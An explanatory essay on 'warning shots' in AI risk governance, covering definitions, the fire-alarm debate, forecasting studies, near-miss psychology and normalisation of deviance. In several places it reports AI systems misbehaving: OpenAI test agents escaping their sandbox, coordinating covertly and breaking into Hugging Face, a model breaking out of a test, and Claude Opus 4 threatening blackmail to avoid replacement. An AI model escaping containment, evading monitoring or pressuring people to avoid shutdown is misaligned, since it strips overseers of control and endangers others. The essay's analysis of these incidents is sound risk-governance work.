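# Warning shots and triggering events in AI risk governance

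## What a warning shot is

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to message one another against OpenAI's intentions, and about 700 that went on to join the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

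A warning shot, in AI governance, is an event, harmful or not, that reveals a larger danger early enough for people to respond. The phrase comes from gunnery, where a ship's crew or checkpoint guards fire past whoever is approaching to show that the next shot could hit. AI warning shots are not deliberate, so observers have to judge whether an event is a sign of a larger danger or only an accident.

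The larger danger usually involves frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People might misuse such a model, for instance to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Its developer might also face a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The Hugging Face agents acted this way on a small scale for about eleven days before a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting them down.

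### Near misses and limited disasters

Some people use "warning shot" to mean a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Others mean a limited disaster, with real victims, that points to a worse one. AISafety.info's introductory page *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but whose developer catches it before it does any harm. This counts as a warning shot under the broad definition, which includes any AI-caused event that inspires concern, but not under the narrow one, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death.

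*Warning shot*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term very narrowly. The definition covers only a global catastrophe that happens to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by raising concern about later catastrophes. The entry suggests "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including an unusually persuasive book. By the entry's definition of a warning shot, nothing AI had done by the end of 2026 qualified, including the Hugging Face incident.

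Other writers define the term by its effect on people. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) requires the event to change the minds of a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is stricter, requiring that more than half of policymakers come away wanting to stop AI development. Such definitions may suit someone planning a campaign, but they can't be used to find out whether warning shots work, because they exclude any event that changed nobody's mind. It seems better to define the term by what an event reveals and when, and to leave people's reactions out of the definition.

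### "A conclusion, not a fact"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has objected that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern had in mind Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which in 2023 threatened some of its users, who were mostly amused. On Gwern's reading, nothing bad happens in a warning shot; if something bad does happen, people call it a shooting. Observers can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they saw a warning or a minor bug that the developer can easily patch. So someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is only promising to worry once something persuades them that the risk is real.

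Gwern also predicted that early warnings would come from AI systems trying to deceive or threaten people before they were good at it, and that these attempts would seem clumsy, even endearing, like a small child's threats. The developer would patch the behaviour, users would joke about it, and the next occurrence would no longer be news.

Gwern's argument is persuasive about near misses but less so about disasters. One reader replied to it by taking "warning shot" to mean harm on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, which is too large to deny and makes politicians feel they must do something. Nobody would dismiss thousands of deaths as a minor bug. But the same reader conceded that if hackers released a rogue AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, the public might see it as a warning about terrorism or cybersecurity rather than AI.

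A large enough harm removes any doubt that something went badly wrong, but people can still disagree about what. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to a book that argues for a halt to frontier AI, imagines a terrorist using AI to build a devastating bioweapon, after which AI companies argue that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence. The Hugging Face incident killed no one, and it was also interpreted in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) focuses on the danger to hospitals, utilities and banks that have not prepared for stronger hacking tools, while OpenAI emphasised agents that take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A government that accepts Axios' account will invest in better cyber defences, while one that accepts OpenAI's may question whether companies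 should be building such agents.

### The fire alarm argument

Much of this debate goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky discusses whether the world will ever get a clear signal that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students had been given a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

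The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm and checks the others, who are also staying calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so anyone can walk out without embarrassment.

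He thought AGI would have no such alarm, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one three years later. If the people doing the work could misread the signs this badly, outsiders had little chance of reading them correctly. He also pointed to a selection effect within AI. The impressive feats it achieves first are the ones whose difficulty people had most overrated, so a sceptic can dismiss each of them. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier for computers than people had thought.

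At various times, people have said that AGI would be near when AI could win at chess or Go, pass the Turing test, make art or drive. AI has now done all of these, but AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that none produced wide agreement that AGI was imminent.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, agreed that fear of looking foolish holds people back. But in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she doubted that alarms remove this fear, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, there was an alarm as well as smoke, and people seated among actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people sat through an alarm waiting for instructions, then left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Grace guessed that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, by giving people an impersonal reason to cite for leaving, and by bringing in an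 authority that has already decided everybody should leave.

Grace also did not think societies usually wait for an alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences backed them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA similarly began with a handful of researchers and built up to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them to the end. On her account, embarrassment slows the growth of concern but does not stop it. She added that people create fire alarms by installing detectors, writing evacuation rules and running drills, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI.

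A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* on the forum LessWrong replied that this somewhat supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the trouble is that alarms seldom arise by themselves. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether concern can build fast enough. Grace's examples show that concern can build from ambiguous evidence, though she admitted that this process did not look obviously adequate for AI.

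Later writers have argued more about whether anyone would act on a clear sign than about whether one will come. Optimists expect weaker AI systems to fail in public before stronger ones can do irreversible damage, and expect the shock to create political will. Pessimists include Nate Soares of MIRI, who argued in 2022 that warning shots probably would not change the situation much. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) is also pessimistic. It assesses AI-caused pandemics, several military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure against criteria such as timeliness, suddenness and attribution to AI, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as adequate. The essay favours an immediate halt to frontier development, and most responses fall short of that. Someone who would settle for compulsory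 incident reports and outside audits should expect more warning shots to succeed.

### From event to measure

Most of these disagreements are about which step in a sequence will fail. For an event to end in better protection:

1. The event occurs while there is still time to act.
2. Someone detects it and discloses it.
3. Investigators attribute it to AI.
4. People read it as a sign of more to come.
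5. It gains attention, and keeps it for a while.
6. It meets a proposal that somebody has already worked out.
7. A government or company turns the proposal into a measure, funds it and enforces it.

The process can fail at any step, so an event may be unlikely to get through all of them even if each step is likely to succeed. If each of the six steps after the event succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about one event in four would complete all six (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). This calculation is only an illustration, because the steps are not independent. A huge disaster makes several of them easier at once.

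Timing is the hardest part to judge in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any useful warning has to come from a much weaker system, whose failures look less frightening. A disaster can also happen early enough to serve as a warning but use up the time left to respond. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic that overwhelms governments while AI development continues at nearly full speed.

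Detection depends heavily on developers. One OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed signal among the company's failures. Disclosure can also be too quiet to have much effect. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), few people noticed when Anthropic reported in April, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment.

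Attribution means establishing that AI caused or materially contributed to an event, and which system or developer was involved. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Attribution was easy in this case because the responsible company investigated itself and disclosed its role. A pathogen that someone designed with an AI model's help might carry no trace of that help.

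Even when the cause of an event is settled, people still have to see it as one example of a larger class, and Gwern's objection applies fully here. A week after OpenAI's admission, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. *Warning shots* (2026) raises the broader worry that societies with a degraded information environment may no longer hear warnings as they once did.

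Salience is how much attention an issue gets compared with other issues. It can stay low even when large majorities tell pollsters that AI worries them, and it fades quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* found that the urgency was gone within a month and that little had come of it except a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

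While attention lasts, a change that opponents had blocked may pass. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a period a policy window. Whoever has a proposal ready has a great advantage, even if the proposal doesn't fit the event very well. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the September 11, 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

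Someone must then fund and enforce the measure. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* estimates that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little about stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater or cleaning indoor air. They have done little more about experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious, even though scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. By August 2025, the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for such experiments, but countries had barely coordinated on limits, and the research continued.

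## Which events could serve as warnings

Some warnings would first appear inside an AI company. Tests might show that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that some survey respondents took that decision as evidence that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold. Tests might also catch a model misbehaving. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company where an engineer planned to replace it, and the model often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. In a containment failure, a model escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

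Employees can also raise the alarm by resigning or testifying. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared AGI.

Outside the companies, people can misuse AI. In 2025 and 2026, hackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal large amounts of private data. An accident can kill someone, as when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A military can use AI in a way that startles onlookers, as when Ukraine captured a position with only unmanned machines in April 2026. An economic shock could also serve as a warning. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model, though investors were worried about Nvidia's sales, not safety.

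Forecasters think a serious event is more likely than not, but perhaps not soon. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050. The median AI expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 70 percent, and the general public said 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly one in six overall. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

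A threshold of fifty deaths is low, and many events that meet it would reveal little about frontier models. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harms and near misses. In some cases people caused harm intentionally, by building systems to do harm, misusing ordinary ones or attacking them. The rest of the harm came from AI errors, failures of human oversight, or the use of a working system in the wrong setting. Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve single-purpose systems. The Uber crash, for example, was a reason to test self-driving cars more carefully, but it was hardly evidence about whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

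### Evidence and political force

When people argue about whether an event was a warning shot, they often confuse whether it justified new safety measures with whether it prompted them. An event can do either without the other. Whether it justifies a measure depends largely on how much it should change a reasonable person's estimate of the danger. The actual response depends on who notices the event, how they feel about it and what they already wanted to do.

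The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the event if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. Suppose that AI agents in a test try to copy themselves to an outside computer. If observers would expect this with 40 percent probability in a world where loss of control is a serious danger, and with 10 percent probability in a world where it isn't, the ratio is 4. The rule for changing one's mind is then:

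new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Two people may agree that an event multiplies the odds of a danger by 4 and still disagree about how likely the danger is. If one of them gave it a 2 percent chance beforehand, the odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, or about 7.5 percent. If the other gave it 30 percent, the odds rise from 30:70 to 120:70, or about 63 percent. The first person still thinks the danger is unlikely, while the second now thinks it is more likely than not. So people can keep disagreeing after an alarming event even if none of them is ignoring it.

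An event that both sides predicted changes neither side's mind. If the agents would try to copy themselves 90 percent of the time in either world, the ratio is 1. A person's new estimate also can't exceed the old one divided by the probability they gave the event beforehand. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the event can go from 2 percent to 2.2 percent at most. This is a good reason to collect predictions in advance, because almost anyone can claim afterward that they expected the event.

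The absence of a warning is also evidence. In the first example, the chance that the agents make no attempt to copy themselves is 60 percent if the danger is real and 90 percent if it isn't, so a test with no attempts should lower a 30 percent belief in the danger to about 22 percent. Anyone who plans to become more worried after a warning should become a little less worried after each year without one, provided that someone was looking for warnings.

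Some analysts think a single probability is the wrong way to describe AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 counting only the known star, and 4/6 counting all the possible ones. The gap comes from ignorance, which CSET considers the main kind of uncertainty about AI. On this view, a confirmed containment failure might raise the lower figure without changing the upper one. This is a fair objection to taking 7.5 and 63 percent literally, since nobody can measure the 40 and 10 percent that produced them. The ratio is still useful for showing whether an event should raise or lower the estimate, and for making people say what they would have expected if they were wrong.

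### How far a disaster would move sceptics

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people what would change their minds. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued in an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

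Participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might shift the participants' views. The researchers turned the best of these into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, usually by 2030, and how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event occurred. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Before considering any event, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After two months of argument, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent.

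A single incident with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would move the sceptics only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. Some online debates about warning shots wrongly attribute this result to escalating incidents with 100,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage. The question about escalation required two incidents within three years, the first with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion. Participants answered it twice, once quickly and once at length. The table gives their median answers and the likelihood ratio each implies for someone starting at 0.10 or 25 percent.

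| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics' estimate | Ratio | Concerned group's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large incident (ten minutes) | 0.25% | 2.5 | 32% | 1.4 |
| Two escalating incidents (ten minutes) | 0.32% | 3.2 | 37% | 1.8 |
| Two escalating incidents (one hour) | 1.3% | 13 | 17% | 0.6 |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown (one hour) | 1.0% | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |

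So the sceptics were more open to persuasion than the misquoted figure suggests, at least after an hour's thought. Their estimates were still far below the limit described above, which would have allowed up to 40 percent because the median sceptic gave the two incidents a 0.25 percent chance. The wording partly explains this, since two expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody would have qualified. The White House put the damage from one piece of malware, NotPetya, at about $10 billion in 2017. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone is far harder than killing many people, and they expected society to respond well to early signs of danger.

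After an hour's thought, the concerned group's estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 17 percent if the two disasters happened. They probably expected an AI that killed 100,000 people to provoke a serious response. This makes the ratios hard to interpret as measures of evidence, because each one reflects both what the event would reveal about AI and how people would respond. An event could be strong evidence that AI is dangerous and still lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Anyone who already trusts society to heed warnings also has little reason to become much more worried when one arrives. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters similarly expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

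The last row of the table is the most encouraging because it involves no harm to anyone. A finding by evaluators would move the sceptics nearly as far as two disasters would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The sceptics gave such a finding a 1 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, while the concerned group gave it 25 percent. If it did not happen, the concerned group's estimate of the risk would drop to about 23 percent.

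The source of a warning also matters. For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the sceptics' would not change. Testimony from a safety researcher who quits a frontier lab may likewise persuade mostly people who already trusted safety researchers.

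An economic event can increase political pressure on the AI industry even when it is evidence of lower risk. Both groups said they would think catastrophe less likely if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, with the sceptics lowering their estimate to 0.05 percent and the concerned group to 10 percent. A crash in AI shares might turn voters against the industry, but if it also caused investment to collapse, these forecasters would worry less.

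These answers come from 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and concern imaginary events. Someone who expects AI to be harmless will probably picture a harmless version of each event, and might react more strongly to a real one. The study also covered only extinction or near-extinction, and many useful measures don't depend on that. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone with that view could support strict rules on frontier models without ever believing that catastrophe is likely.

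### Eight criteria

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, the 2026 essay that doubts any warning shot will bring an adequate response, is mostly about political force. It gives eight criteria for an event that would lead to effective action:

- Likely: the event has a reasonable chance of happening.
- Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
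- Sudden: it happens fast enough for people to experience it as a moment.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what observers had thought plausible, so they can't write it off as bad luck.
- Attributed: people believe that AI caused it.
- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, and not keener on it.
- Response available: a worked-out policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

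An event meets the attribution criterion if people think AI caused it, whether or not AI did. A blackout that the public wrongly blamed on AI could therefore meet all eight criteria without being evidence that AI is dangerous. The list helps predict which events will move people, but doesn't show whether their reaction is justified.

Armed robots do well on the visceral criterion, because decades of films have taught audiences to fear them and footage of a machine hunting a person needs no explanation. An incident involving them is also likely, because they are already in use. Small drones have hunted people in Ukraine since 2024, Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots, and Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of 2026.

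Each step has followed closely on the last, which makes any one of them less likely to serve as a warning. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and the press covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. The essay suggests that the shock might come when viewers see machines suppress a crowd of their fellow citizens. Even then, people might blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer rather than the companies developing frontier models. A backlash is also doubtful, because Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers may well want more of them.

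Armed robots are also weak evidence of a loss of control. Hoffmann classes weapons and targeting systems as harm by design, which requires no malfunction because the developer and the user both intend the harm. The evidence would be stronger if a robot turned on its own side or ignored an order to stop.

Military command systems are worse warnings on nearly every count. The American Maven Smart System, which gathers sensor data and helps select targets, has been in development since 2017 and has an estimated 80,000 users. According to the essay, computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and adding language models made it five times faster again. This is a big change in how wars are fought, but it happened gradually and much of it is secret. The officers who work with the system have no obvious reason to object. Those who are sceptical at first reportedly come to accept it as they use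 it, and news that a rival had caught up would make them want to move faster.

A false alarm might be a more effective warning. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) lists AI-related false alarms in early-warning systems among the dangers to nuclear stability. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles to a president, the event would be sudden, frightening and easy to trace, at least for those in the room. It would also give people a reason to keep AI out of that role, whatever they think about superintelligence. But governments hide such events. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the public did not hear about it until the 1990s.

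The essay also considers a quieter military event, in which a frontier model writes software that lets one drone defeat ten others with the same hardware. Generals would notice this immediately and would probably respond by buying the software.

### How good the criteria are

The criteria are not independent, so an event's passes and fails should not be counted as separate pieces of information. Sudden events tend to be visceral and unexpected too. People don't turn against AI over an event they don't attribute to it, so an event that fails on attribution will usually fail on backlash as well. Other criteria conflict with each other. The most shocking events may need more capable AI, and so come later, when less time is left to respond.

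Although "likely" and "unexpected" also seem to conflict, an event can be both because different people expect different things. In the 2026 survey, experts thought a major AI-caused event was much more likely than the public did. An event that people who study AI consider likely could therefore still shock most voters.

Backlash is the most debatable item on the list. The essay requires it, arguing that only hostility to further AI development will produce restraints strong enough to prevent human extinction. It even treats a turn towards making society more resilient as undermining a warning shot. But many useful measures need no hostility to AI. A government can keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons, for instance, and still be enthusiastic about AI. Air crashes have led to many safety rules without turning passengers against flying. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign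 nationals' access to two Anthropic models using export controls, which a government can impose while still wanting its own AI companies to win.

The criterion makes more sense given that the essay favours a halt, as MIRI does. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain MIRI's position by comparing four futures: an internationally agreed halt, a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider the risk unacceptable in all but the first. If they are right, a disaster that leads only to better cyber defences is a wasted warning and the backlash criterion is correct, but anyone who rejects their view will find it too strict.

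Even MIRI's agenda doesn't depend on public backlash against AI at every stage. Barnett and Scher want governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work if they decide to. They argue that this would be worth having even for people who doubt that AI will escape control, because it would also help against terrorism. An event that made governments more afraid of terrorism could therefore help get the off switch built, regardless of what the public thought of AI.

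A better criterion would be whether the event points people towards a measure that would reduce the danger it reveals. Armed robots would fare only slightly better by this criterion, because the obvious response to them is a rule that covers only armed robots. Pandemics and cyberattacks would fare much better, because improved defences against them would count as a success. The rest of the list describes what gets attention reasonably well, though nobody has tested it against a large set of past events.

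### Staged demonstrations

If a harmless finding can persuade people, there is a clear reason to produce one on purpose. In 2022, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set their drug-discovery software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, but the researchers made none of them. A demonstration like this can happen early and without injuries, and AI's involvement is known from the start.

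Demonstrations are less convincing because the people who run them want them to succeed. Suppose a perfectly safe model does something alarming in 3 percent of artificial scenarios. A team that tries 100 independent scenarios has about a 95 percent chance of seeing alarming behaviour in at least one (1 − 0.97^100). If the team publishes only that one, the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however disturbing the transcript. Critics similarly doubted that Anthropic's blackmail test revealed much about ordinary use, because the company had built the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. Researchers can answer much of this objection by reporting how often the behaviour occurred and in how many scenarios.

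It helps more to involve sceptics before a demonstration. A minister or general could describe a result that would convince them that action was needed, and say what they would then support. If the demonstration produces that result, they can't easily call it a trick. The people who staged it still learn something if it fails.

No one should cause a real disaster to alert people to AI risk, or let one happen by keeping quiet about a known flaw. People who plan how to use warning shots well generally say so explicitly. The victims would not have consented, and nobody can be sure of containing a released pathogen or piece of malware. The benefit is also doubtful, since the median sceptic in the forecasting study would still have thought catastrophe very unlikely after two disasters. And once investigators found out who was responsible, the public would mainly learn that this person was dangerous.

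Even an honest test needs care: the Hugging Face break-in began as one.

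## How people read accidents and near misses

When a safeguard fails and nobody is hurt, some people conclude that disaster was close, and others conclude that the system can withstand such failures. In experiments, people tend to be reassured unless something about the event makes them picture the harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. The near miss differed from the failure only by luck. A design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be aligned with the sun in a way that let it keep sending data. Participants rated this manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

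In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could break. Dillon and Tinsley showed all of them data on past failures but gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option. They seem to have felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An engineer could likewise give the same 5 percent chance of failure as last year and be more comfortable with it.

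Expertise does little to prevent complacency after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters made choices about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate.

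The effect can also reverse. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and says that a reminder of the possible harm makes a near miss feel vulnerable.

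Reactions to near misses depend partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how readily someone sees near misses as signs of vulnerability. The scores helped predict how people would react to a near-miss disaster scenario. Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed than evidence from experiments. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm safety, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more cautious and some in which they made farmers less cautious. Some evidence suggests that the caution wears off.

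### When reassurance is reasonable

Feeling safer after a near miss is not always a mistake. For a disaster to happen, a fault has to occur and then cause harm:

risk of disaster = chance of a fault × chance that a fault causes harm

A harmless fault is evidence that faults are more common than people thought, but also that they are less dangerous. Suppose a company believes its agents have a 1 percent chance of escaping from a given test and, if they escape, a 50 percent chance of doing serious harm. It isn't confident in either number. After one harmless escape, it might reasonably revise them to 2 percent and 33 percent, so the overall risk of serious harm rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 percent.

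If the company instead knows from long experience that agents escape in half of all tests, another escape barely changes its estimate of how common escapes are. If the event still lowers its estimate of the chance that an escape causes harm from 50 to 33 percent, its estimate of the overall risk falls from 25 to about 17 percent. An outsider who had thought escapes nearly impossible and an insider who had seen dozens can therefore rationally change their estimates in opposite directions after the same event, with the insider's estimate remaining far higher than the outsider's.

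This reasoning works only if the next escape resembles the earlier ones. A weak model's escape gives little evidence of what a stronger model would do once it got out.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers had found that gas had eroded one of the rings, though the design allowed for no erosion. They judged the risk acceptable because the flight had gone well, there was a second ring as a backup, and tests suggested that a ring could lose much more rubber and still hold. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

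The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. As *Disaster Incubation* summarises the idea, groups gradually develop a work culture that accepts or overlooks certain risks. Vaughan argued that NASA managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule, and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. Normalisation is related to habituation, the loss of alarm when similar events recur or worsen gradually. But in normalisation the organisation also changes its standard of what is acceptable, so even a newcomer who is alarmed will find paperwork showing that the fault is within limits.

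The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against it because the forecast was much colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The evidence was stronger than anyone in the discussion realised, because they had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at flights with undamaged rings. It found damage on all four launches with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

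This supports a rival explanation in Vice's *How mistakes were made*, that some people knew the risks but did not communicate them clearly, so managers may have understood the numbers without grasping the danger to the crew. A better chart might well have stopped that launch, but it would not have undone more than four years of accepting damage to a part that was meant to have none. The successful flights were also real evidence, but they took place on warmer days.

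NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia. On earlier flights, foam had come off the fuel tank and hit shuttles without destroying one. In 2003, a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the management researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Columbia launched when staff were reporting few near misses. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes a similar problem in medicine, where staff violate recognised standards for years until the violations seem normal.

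AI companies may be following the same pattern. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that the Hugging Face break-in felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, it announced that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox, the software barrier meant to contain it. The employee said that the company always tried to patch such holes but could not patch everything "a creative AI can do".

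That is one person's account, and it shows that escapes had become common, not that staff had stopped worrying about them, since the employee sounds worried. A better sign of normalisation, from the same interview, is that OpenAI carefully monitored agents working on its Codex coding platform but did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation. OpenAI knew its models sometimes broke out of sandboxes, so by leaving tests unmonitored it had in practice accepted some of that risk, though the gap could also have been an oversight.

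How people tell these stories probably matters too. Anthropic learned that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when a researcher, eating lunch in a park, received an email from it. That can easily sound like a funny story. Booth presents the Hugging Face break-in as a near-disaster, pointing out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. If the hurricane results apply to AI, describing incidents as near-disasters should lead to more precautions.

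### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal potential

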